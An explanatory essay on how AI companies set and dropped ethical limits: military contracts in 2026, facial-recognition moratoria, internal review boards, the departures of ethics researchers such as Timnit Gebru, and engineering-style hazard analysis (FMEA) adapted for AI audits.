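In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its existing contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for compromised foreign firms, and told military contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted versions of the new terms.

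AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked CEO Sundar Pichai on 27 April to refuse classified military work. Google signed a deal to allow such work at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

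The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought this wording placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google has no veto over lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, considered the terms looser than OpenAI's, which seemed to include a real guarantee against some domestic surveillance. He warned, however, that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee.

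The word "lawful" rules out less than it may seem to. American agencies can legally buy location records and other personal data from brokers. If they feed enough of it to an AI model, they can assemble a detailed picture of somebody's life without a warrant.

Google also doesn't learn what officers ask its models on classified networks, or what they do with the answers, because those networks have no connection to the public internet. The employees' letter gave this as the reason for refusing classified work altogether. Hassabis defended a test of whether the benefits of a use outweigh its harms, but Turner asks how Google can apply that test when it doesn't know what the use is.

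Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms, after its entry had advanced. It cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg showed that it had withdrawn after an internal ethics review. The two decisions fit the factors of 2018 fairly well. Software for commanding a swarm is custom work with an obvious military purpose, whereas Gemini is a general tool and rivals offer similar ones. But a general model can also help to choose targets, and Google would not find out if this happened on a classified network. A Google researcher told Nolan that today's models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but was more worried about the precedent for later models.

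### The resignations of 2026

Turner left on 9 June. He had spent months trying to prevent the contract and hoped that Dean would threaten to resign over it. René Mayrhofer, a senior figure in Android security, resigned the same month over the company's military ties and its retreat from earlier ethical and environmental commitments, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who thought Google's oversight was inadequate for military work, and Sofia Liguori, an engineer working on electricity grids, also left DeepMind in October.

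Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not keep working for a company that was going to help kill people. She spoke publicly even though, by her account, her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Breese credits her with helping to get Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff, but her protest did not change the Pentagon contract.

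Dean left in August to start a company, and Hassabis stepped aside from running DeepMind. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon deal caused either move, but Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that some people inside Google blamed low morale for part of the delay to a new Gemini model.

Google maintains that it reviews public-sector contracts consistently and that they comply with its AI Principles, according to a spokesperson quoted in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the BBC's interviews with the departing staff. Compliance has been easier since February 2025, because the principles no longer exclude weapons.

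### Whether to sell to democratic governments

Hassabis argues for working with governments because the world has become more dangerous and democratic values are not certain to prevail. Google's post left out other arguments for doing so. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but neither has much influence over the views of Google's engineers. An army with worse software may also kill more bystanders. And if one company refuses the work, another may do it instead, as Palantir did when it took over Maven.

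In reply, Turner grants the danger but argues that even if democracies need military AI, a company can supply some uses and refuse others. He wrote a 25-page proposal that allowed missile defence and logistics but required human control over each use of force against people. It also barred the military from using AI to turn bulk data into files on people who were not already under investigation, and provided for an independent auditor. He sent it to Hassabis, who referred it to senior policy staff, but they never gave Turner an assessment.

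He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms and that xAI would have sold its models anyway. He hoped that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have been much harder to replace than any one of them. His reasoning makes some sense, because the argument that a rival will sell anyway gets stronger each time a company acts on it. By May, Nolan notes, Google could point out that other companies had agreed too.

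The appeal to democracy is a stronger objection to a company that wants to decide which wars are just than to one that declines to sell a particular product. Suppliers in a democracy are normally free to decline, and the government can then buy from somebody else. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon went further and tried to stop other military contractors from using the company's products. According to Turner, a judge later called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

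### Facial recognition

Microsoft called for a law on face recognition before it stopped selling the technology to the police. In July 2018 its president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to regulate it, arguing that one company's restraint could not control how a whole society used the technology. That December he warned of a commercial race to the bottom and announced six principles that Microsoft would follow until there was a law, including notice, consent and lawful surveillance. He later said that the company had turned down a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. His reason, that the software would make too many mistakes with women and minorities, was a good one, but it would apply only until the software improved.

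Amazon kept selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police despite objections. Police in Washington County, Oregon, used it to compare suspects with old booking photographs, and by 2019 were paying about $7 a month for it. Civil liberties groups, some shareholders and some of Amazon's own employees asked the company to stop, as did many AI researchers after the follow-up to *Gender Shades* found high error rates in the software.

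A policeman murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020, and protests spread across the country. Within three weeks, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had announced different limits on their facial recognition businesses.

| | What the company stopped | What it left open | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Offering "general purpose" face recognition or analysis to anybody | Systems built for one customer | Won a £54.7 million contract in 2023 for a British government system that matches fingerprints and faces |
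| Amazon, 10 June | Police use of Rekognition's face recognition, for one year | Use by groups that look for trafficked or missing people | Extended the pause in 2021 "until further notice" |
| Microsoft, 11 June | Sales to US police departments until Congress passes a law grounded in human rights | Federal agencies and foreign police, which its statement did not mention | Wrote the ban into the terms of its face service in 2022, and in 2024 extended it to the OpenAI models it hosts |

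IBM's refusal sounded the broadest because it applied to every customer, but it covered only "general purpose" facial recognition, and that phrase mattered as much as "principal purpose" had for Google. When journalists asked about the British contract, IBM answered that the system was not general-purpose and that the government was not using it for mass surveillance. IBM had told Congress in 2020 that it opposed mass surveillance and racial profiling, and a database for identifying suspects doesn't necessarily involve either. But people who read the headlines in June 2020 would probably have been surprised that IBM was matching faces for the police three years later.

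Amazon's terms now define its pause more narrowly than its announcement did. The pause covers police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, and exempts searches for missing people. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, described as searching images for things such as weapons and nudity. Amazon denied that this broke its promise. Microsoft has tightened its rules, and since 2024 has also barred police worldwide from using AI models it hosts to recognize faces live on body and dashboard cameras.

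American police kept using face recognition despite these refusals, because they bought most of it from other companies. As with Maven, the refusals mostly changed which companies made the sale. Detroit officers who wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 had used a system from DataWorks Plus, a little-known firm, with recognition software from two other suppliers. None of the three firms joined the moratorium.

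### Why some limits lasted longer

Google's weapons list lasted six years and eight months. The limits on face recognition have lasted six and a half years so far, slightly less than Google's list. Amazon and Microsoft have not announced an end to theirs, but it is too early to call them permanent.

Precise wording has helped with compliance. Amazon's sales staff can tell whether a customer is a police department more easily than anyone can determine a technology's principal purpose. But precise wording also shows customers exactly what is still available, and it can't stop a company from deleting the rule, as Google did with its list in 2025.

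Staff pressure led Google to create its list, and it had a longer effect than managers may have wanted. In March 2026, according to reports Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven. But staff pressure was not enough to make Google keep the list. Nearly one in twenty employees signed the 2018 petition, while the 2026 letter drew about a thousand signatures, or roughly one in two hundred employees. The comparison is a little unfair, since the letter came only hours before the signing. But Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that Google has since closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs have weakened the staff. At Amazon, employees failed to stop sales to police in 2018, and the company acted only after nationwide protests.

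The small sums at stake better explain why the companies refused. Maven was worth a few million dollars to Google in 2018, and Amazon was charging an Oregon sheriff only a few dollars. Google kept its refusal while it had little to lose, but dropped it when refusing became expensive. By 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon could lose years of government business and be treated as a security risk.

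Laws can restrict facial recognition in ways that a company can't reverse on its own. Illinois has required consent for the collection of face data since 2008, and lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under that law, then in November 2021 shut down the system that recognised people in users' photographs and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The European Union has banned most live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025. Microsoft's promise lasts only until Congress passes a law, so critics had reason to ask what kind of law the company wanted. In 2020, Washington State passed a law that Microsoft supported, sponsored by a state senator who worked there, which regulated police use of facial recognition without banning it.

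Anthropic is the exception to the argument from cost, because it kept its limits when they were very expensive. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks. Anthropic's limits were also in a signed contract, so the Pentagon had to ask for their removal and Anthropic had to refuse or give way in public, whereas Google's were on a web page that Google could change alone. Turner concludes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation are safer than relying on principled people to stand firm. A contract makes it harder to abandon a limit quietly, but Anthropic's contract did not keep its models in use on either side's terms.

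## Review boards and ethics staff inside the companies

Anthropic's limits were in a signed contract, but most of the companies' other promises depended on someone inside the firm deciding what they meant for a particular project. To make these decisions, Microsoft set up a review body in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018. These committees or teams judge whether an AI project may go ahead. The companies also hired full-time ethics staff to advise engineers, write guidance and test products.

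### A Google review, step by step

Google began in 2018 with a central Responsible Innovation team of about six people. VentureBeat reported that by that December Google had completed more than 100 reviews and said that most of the projects had complied with its principles. Some large divisions later added their own committees. Google described the review process in *The AI Principles Review Process* and *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

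1. A team asks for a review, or the reviewers pick out a project themselves from new research papers and product ideas. They identify which of Google's principles it touches.
2. The reviewers estimate the scale of the possible benefits and harms. They consult Google's specialists in privacy, security and fairness, and look for similar cases that Google has already decided.
3. They recommend tests, such as a check for unfair bias, and suggest changes. Sometimes they bring in outside experts, for instance on human rights.
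4. They approve the project, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The decision can become a precedent.
5. If a project might affect several products, the case goes to the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior executives, who make the final decision.

For the second step, Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives a formula close to the engineers' one:

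risk = magnitude of harm × likelihood × frequency.

The hospital's dose calculator fits it, with the number of calculations a year as the frequency. Google's reviewers first assess the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any precautions, and then choose precautions to match. They also consider the harm of not launching, such as late diagnoses that a new tool would have prevented. This is sensible in medicine, but almost any product benefits someone, so it also gives every team an argument for launching.

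Reviewers seldom have figures like the hospital's, so precedent matters more. In 2018 the ATRC upheld a proposal from Google's cloud division not to sell general-purpose face recognition until the company had worked through the technical and policy questions. It also told the division to look at narrower products. After several years of consultation, the division built a service that recognises only celebrities, and the ATRC approved it. Mittelstadt had complained that AI developers lacked the stock of past cases that hospitals rely on, and Google was trying to build one. The courts that settled the hospitals' hardest cases published their reasons, but Google has published only examples, so outsiders can't check whether its reviewers treat similar projects alike.

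One of the published examples concerns Imagen, a model that makes pictures from typed descriptions. Reviewers foresaw fake photographs of real people, violent scenes and pornography, so Google at first blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. Testers were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could draw people. That competition led Google's researchers to generate 20,000 artificial faces and test whether existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. It could, so Google allowed people in the pictures as long as no face looked like a photograph. Google still kept Imagen from the public in 2022 because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

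According to Google, its reviewers decided in 2020 or 2021 not to release models that make photorealistic faces, for fear of misinformation. They let another team publish photographs labelled with each person's apparent age and gender, on condition that it also published a data card, a short document explaining the collection's contents and limits. Researchers need such labels to test for bias.

Google reported "thousands" of reviews from 2019 to 2022, including "hundreds" by its central team in 2022 alone, and more than 200 employees working full time on responsible AI. It approved most of the 2022 projects for launch, provided that the teams followed the reviewers' suggestions. These figures don't include the number of refusals. The number of reviews also isn't the number of products reviewed, because one product could have several reviews. LaMDA, a language model built for conversation,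 had eleven.

### Microsoft and IBM

Microsoft assigned advice and decisions to separate bodies. Its advisory committee, Aether, is made up of specialists, engineering leaders and representatives of the main divisions, and runs working groups on subjects such as fairness. The Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, writes the company's rules and reviews what Microsoft calls "sensitive uses". Employees must report a project if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft counted more than 900 such reports between 2019 and 2023, nearly 300 of them in the final year.

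Requiring teams to submit sensitive uses for review has an advantage over Google's open invitation, because the teams that most need a review may be the least likely to ask for one. The requirement still relies on engineers to recognise that they are building something sensitive.

IBM's AI Ethics Board consists of about 20 department leaders. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, co-chairs it with the company's global leader for AI ethics. At all three companies, the people who made the final decisions were employees, mostly senior ones, who could stop a project and were also responsible for the company's sales.

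### What the boards turned down

In 2021 the heads of ethics at the three companies described some of their decisions to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried in full. The most expensive refusal was probably Google's decision not to build a lending system. In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud division to build a system for deciding whom to lend to. The division thought credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but the system would have had to learn from past lending and so might have repeated past discrimination. In October the committee that reviewed custom deals, known inside Google as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project.

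The Lemonaid committee had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who ran responsible AI at the division, and her counterpart in sales both wanted a general ruling. The committee therefore barred all such deals until research on bias had advanced far enough. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the company's doubts about credit scoring to 2017 and says that a separate committee turned down a standard credit product in 2019 and again in 2020. The ban was still in force at the end of 2021.

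Google also held back software that reads emotions from faces. The ATRC ruled in 2020 that people in different cultures connect expressions with feelings differently. Another cloud committee, Iced Tea, blocked 13 planned emotion categories, including embarrassment and contentment, and began to reconsider four that Google had been selling since 2015. It was thinking of replacing those four with descriptions of movements, such as a frown or a smile.

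Microsoft's sensitive-uses panel spent more than two years debating software that could imitate a voice from a short sample. The software might restore speech to people who had lost it, but it could also be used to fake a politician's speech. The panel consulted Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft released the software fully in February 2021, but customers needed the speaker's consent and the approval of trained staff. Early in the pandemic, IBM's review board refused to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and masks for a client, reasoning that people could do the checks by hand without anyone keeping photographs.

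These decisions are good evidence that the boards could refuse projects, sometimes ones that paying customers or a division of the company wanted, but weaker evidence of how much difference the boards made. Reuters learned of the decisions from the people who ran the boards, who had an interest in describing their best work. Refusing could also be prudent, since discrimination in lending is illegal in the United States and a bank would have blamed its supplier.

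Suppose two companies each review 2,000 projects and refuse ten. At one, engineers know the rules and drop their worst ideas before review, so the ten refusals understate the board's influence. At the other, the board approves nearly everything, and the ten projects it refused would have made little money. Both companies could truthfully publish the same numbers and describe the same kind of refusal to a reporter. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know, for every case, what the team proposed, what it changed, whether it kept to the conditions and, if the project was refused, what it might have earned. The outsider would also need to know which projects went ahead without a review.

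It is unclear who reviewed Google's deals. Reuters described Lemonaid as a group of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Google's report for the same year says that four senior executives sit on its deal committee and must all agree. Perhaps the four decided and the others advised, but neither account explains the difference.

Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that transparent, independent committees might be better than any other solution, but he did not expect companies to create them and preferred outside oversight.

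### Companies without a board

Google, Microsoft and IBM reported more internal ethics work than most companies. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) looked for evidence that companies were acting on their principles. It covered 24 firms, mostly American and European, that built their own AI and had either published principles or joined the Partnership on AI. Fourteen had reported no concrete steps to govern their AI work, two had only made their teams more diverse, and eight had set up some kind of ethics committee or advisory group.

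Half the firms had produced no training courses, guidance or software for responsible AI. De Laat concluded that Google, Microsoft and IBM could not fairly be accused of ethics washing, which is using the language of ethics to improve an image without changing conduct. He based this conclusion largely on their free software tools. Those tools are useful, but they are indirect evidence about a company's own decisions, because it can give away a program that measures bias and still sell a biased product.

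De Laat relied on what companies had published in English. He could have missed a firm that didn't publicize its work, and he had no way to test whether a committee listed on a website did anything. DeepMind, for example, was one of only three firms he credited with both an internal ethics committee and formal advice from outsiders.

### DeepMind's board and Google's council

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of its technology. They wanted the most powerful systems DeepMind might build to be overseen by people who would not simply answer to Google. Google agreed to the board but never published its members' names, and according to later press accounts it met only once.

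In 2017 DeepMind created a research group, Ethics & Society, with a panel of outside fellows. The group's researchers studied the effects of AI alongside the teams that built DeepMind's systems, but did not approve or refuse those teams' work. According to TIME, DeepMind's founders tried again in 2021 to win more autonomy from Google and failed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group.

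Google's own attempt at outside advice was public and even shorter-lived. On 26 March 2019 it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. Its members included Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher who had compared AI principles with medical ones; Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath; William Burns, a former American diplomat; and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington.

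James had opposed legal protections for transgender people, and the foundation had campaigned against action on climate change. On 1 April, Google employees published a petition for her removal, and more than 2,000 of them signed it within days. They argued that Google was putting "proximity to power" ahead of the people its products might harm, and that faulty AI already treated transgender people badly. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had withdrawn on 30 March, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Floridi called the appointment of James a grave error but did not resign.

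On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google dissolved the council. It said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. James replied in the *Washington Post* that her critics had misrepresented her and would not tolerate a conservative even as an adviser. She had a point that a company with customers of every political opinion needs to hear from more than one side. Her opponents replied that Google could have chosen from many conservatives who had not campaigned against the rights of a group its software was likely to affect.

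The council would have had little power even if everyone had welcomed its members, because it could advise Google but not stop a project. Google had completed 100 reviews in its first six months, so at that rate the members would have faced about 50 new cases at each quarterly meeting. They could have commented on general policy, or on the few cases that Google chose to show them. By de Laat's count, none of the five largest companies with an ethics committee had a formal outside group in early 2021.

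### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

After co-writing *Gender Shades*, Timnit Gebru joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI research team with Margaret Mitchell. Their team studied the harms of AI, including the kinds of AI Google sold, and published its results. Gebru and Mitchell did not run the product reviews.

In October 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell submitted a paper to a fairness conference with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. It warned about the environmental harm of very large language models and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google approved the paper but in November told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a leaving date after her holiday. She also wrote to an internal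 mailing list for women, advising colleagues to stop working on the company's diversity programmes because nobody held its leaders to account.

On 2 December a manager replied that Google accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect, and said her message to the mailing list was inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

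Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave staff the company's account the next day. He said the authors had submitted the paper for approval one day before the conference deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He said the reviewers found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru had demanded the names of everyone they had consulted, and Google respected her decision to leave.

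Her colleagues answered that authors submitted just under half of Google's papers with a day's notice or less, and that the company had never enforced a two-week rule. The paper had more than 120 references, and the authors could have added any that were missing, as referees normally ask. The conference accepted it. Google's claim that she resigned is also weak. She had offered to discuss a leaving date if talks failed, which is different from leaving, and Google chose when and how she left. It is less clear how much of the decision was about the paper, because the manager's letter cited the mailing list.

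Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. On 9 December, Sundar Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company, and promised to examine what had happened. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" earlier in the year, and that a manager had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. This supports the view that Google's objections were not only about citations.

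Mitchell then used a program to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and sex discrimination and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts can be true, since most large companies would discipline an employee for copying confidential files, and Mitchell copied them because she did not trust Google to investigate itself.

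Google announced changes the same week. It combined its scattered responsible-AI research teams into a single organisation led by Marian Croak, a senior engineer. According to its report for 2021, Google also made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, appointed personnel specialists to review certain sensitive departures, and more than doubled its staff-retention team. It did so after the departure of "a prominent researcher", whom it did not name. The changes might make another such exit less chaotic, but they did not give Google's researchers a right to publish findings that its managers dislike.

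That year the ATRC also considered large language models, the subject of the disputed paper. Within a year of the dispute, it decided internally that research could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any such model without a full review.

### Working as an "ethics owner"

The best evidence on daily life in these jobs comes from three small interview studies. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people responsible for ethics at well-known technology companies, whom they call "ethics owners". They found that companies tended to fit the new work into three older Silicon Valley beliefs. The first is a belief in merit, which leads people to assume that clever, well-meaning engineers can settle moral questions themselves. The second is that technology solves problems, which leads people to want a tool or a checklist. The third is trust in the market,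 which makes it hard to justify precautions that customers will not pay for.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Most described companies that acted only after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Employees often volunteered for ethics work on top of their official jobs, and problems that nobody clearly owned went unfixed. The practitioners wanted companies to look for risks before a project began and to reward the people who did so.

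For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Of these, 21 mostly had experience of responsible-AI work, and four worked on machine learning without that focus. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened to delay a launch, because the managers responsible for releasing products held the power. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of somebody else's release.

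Companies also rewarded measurable results, such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on its users' attention had to prove that slowing the spread of harmful material would save more money than it lost, and never saw anyone do so. When ethics staff offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach. Nobody had an answer, for much the same reason that courts have none. Chouldechova's theorem shows that a risk score can't always meet every measure of fairness at once. One researcher very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead told teams that she would help them make a better product.

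Frequent reorganisations undid much of this persuasion. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Some products never reached the ethics staff. Academics had repeatedly criticised one company for racial bias in its software, but one of its directors told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that such issues rarely arose there.

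Ethics workers had no authority to stop anything, so they had to take personal risks to do it. One man who had started his company's ethics programme left because he expected that, if a serious fault came to light near a launch, he would become the whistle-blower, with no protection. Others said that the strain fell most heavily on people from groups harmed by biased software, who were often the most committed to the work, and several mentioned Gebru.

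Samples this small can't show how common these experiences are. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, but confidentiality agreements kept others from taking part, and some of them may have had worse experiences. One of the four researchers behind the 2023 study worked at Google. Still, in all the studies, staff could advise but seldom decide, which is consistent with the companies' own accounts, in which executives settle the hard cases. Ali and colleagues reject the idea that the work was only for show. Ethics staff did change products, particularly when teams consulted them early, but the result depended heavily on the individuals involved.

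### Moving the teams

Microsoft cut its ethics staff while keeping its review body. Its Ethics & Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft reduced it to about seven in October 2022. According to the newsletter Platformer, an executive told the team that CEO Satya Nadella and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft dismissed the rest of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

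Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which it kept. The reply is partly fair, because a specialist inside a product team may hear about a feature sooner. But former team members said that they had worked out how the office's general rules applied to particular designs, and that nobody had clearly taken over that job. Twitter had dismissed its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team a year later.

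Google repeatedly moved its ethics staff. In 2022 it put the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, calling this a milestone reflecting the "growing maturity" of its system. Compliance departments deal with legal duties that product managers can't ignore, so the move could have strengthened the reviewers, but it may also have made it harder for them to object to something that was legal but wrong. In January 2024 the team lost its leader and Google began to restructure it, according to four people cited in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

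That April, Google moved other responsible-AI teams from its research division to DeepMind so that they would "be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to the company's statement quoted in Fox Business's *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. In August 2026, Google announced that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would leave DeepMind in early September for global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

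The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the teams building Gemini were doing. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. These details come from a single *Wall Street Journal* report based on an internal email. Other outlets have repeated the report, including Blueprint for Free Speech in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

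Some of the coverage overstates how much the change breaks with past practice. The compliance office that took in the Responsible Innovation team in 2022 was already part of global affairs, whose head, Kent Walker, had announced the first review results in 2018. The testers were not independent inside DeepMind either, since they worked for the organisation under pressure to release the next model. Global affairs is further from that pressure, but its job includes persuading governments that Google's products are safe, so it has a reason to dislike alarming test results.

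Access is the more serious worry, because people who test whether a model could help with biological weapons need to get it early and know what its builders have changed since the last version. Google made the same argument in 2024 when it moved staff closer to the models. Google (2026) says that its AI launches still undergo expert reviews. But if a review starts late, the experts end up asking for a delay just before a launch, which is when the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had the least success.

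## Hazard analysis and documentation borrowed from engineering

A reviewer who joins a project early has to find problems that nobody has run into yet. Engineers who design aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have methods for this, and between 2018 and 2022 researchers in and around the AI companies tried to adapt them. They borrowed procedures for working out what could go wrong, and standard documents that describe what a component does and where it may fail, written for the next person to use it.

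### Failure mode and effects analysis

The American military published a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, and engineers later applied it to the space shuttle and nuclear power plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps of an FMEA.

1. List the product's components, or the things it has to do.
2. For each one, list the ways it could fail, which engineers call failure modes.
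3. Write down the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Write down the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Write down the existing checks and score detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means that the checks would almost certainly miss the fault.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Deal with the highest numbers first, then score everything again.

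Rismani and colleagues make an easy mistake by printing the detection score backwards. Their scale runs from least to most likely to be detected, which would put the most obvious faults at the top of the list.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary product that suits the method, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. An analysis of the booth might start like this, with made-up scores.

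| Failure | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera ignores some older customers' smiles | They pay and get no picture | Too few older faces in the training photographs | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 |
| Strangers can open the stored pictures | Somebody copies photographs of children | A wrong setting on the server | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Camera fires when nobody is smiling | A wasted print | The program mistakes talking for smiling | 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 |

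The missed smiles score highest mainly because an ordinary accuracy test would hide them. If 5 per cent of customers are over 70 and the camera misses the smiles of half of them, it can still work for 97.5 per cent of customers overall. If the company tested each age group separately, its engineers would probably notice the fault before launch, so the detection score would drop from 8 to 3 and the risk priority number to 5 × 6 × 3 = 90. The leak also scores 90 (9 × 2 × 5), so the number alone gives the same priority to a fault that leaves a customer needing a refund and one that gives a stranger a collection of children's photographs.

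Scores can multiply to 90 in 21 different ways. Their product has no fixed meaning because the scores are only ranks, and a severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. The tie disappears when real quantities replace the scores. If a leak does $1 million of harm once in a million sessions, it costs an average of $1 a session. If a missed smile does $10 of harm once in a hundred sessions, it costs an average of 10 cents.

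Engineers know about this flaw. In 2019 a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication with a table that gives the most weight to severity. Listing the failures takes most of the work anyway, and the list helps however the scores are used.

### An audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used FMEA to look for ethical risks in a large commercial AI system. Most of them worked at Google at the time, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They wanted a company's own staff to audit AI systems before launch against the company's published principles. Outside audits such as *Gender Shades* usually happen after launch and can cover only a system's outputs, not its training data or earlier versions.

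| Stage | What the auditors do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for, whom it could affect and which principles apply | An ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and begin the FMEA | A map of the people involved and a report on the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather the engineers' records and ask for whatever is missing | A checklist, with documents on the data and the model |
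| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the worst risks in the FMEA | Test results and a chart that rates each ethical risk high, middle or low |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | A finished FMEA, a repair plan, a design history file and a summary report |

The framework takes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), checklists and traceability from aerospace. Traceability means being able to follow each requirement through to the part of the design that meets it. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions on the checklists because people answer them without thinking.

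The design history file comes from medicine. American makers of medical devices must keep one as evidence of how they designed and tested a product. The idea of intended use also comes from medicine. It determines how strict the controls should be, so a program used to recognise cats needs less scrutiny than the same program used to find tumours.

The role of internal auditor comes from finance, where an employee can normally see any record and question anyone in the firm. The interviews in the mapping stage follow that practice.

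The photo booth's auditors realise that the camera would fail some customers with autism and some from places where people do not smile for photographs. They also find that only 22 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people over 46. They might recommend training on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on, and the company could then go ahead.

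Raji and colleagues also imagine a client who wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could result in a child's death. The audit may end with the company stalling or cancelling the project, an option the fairness toolkits left out.

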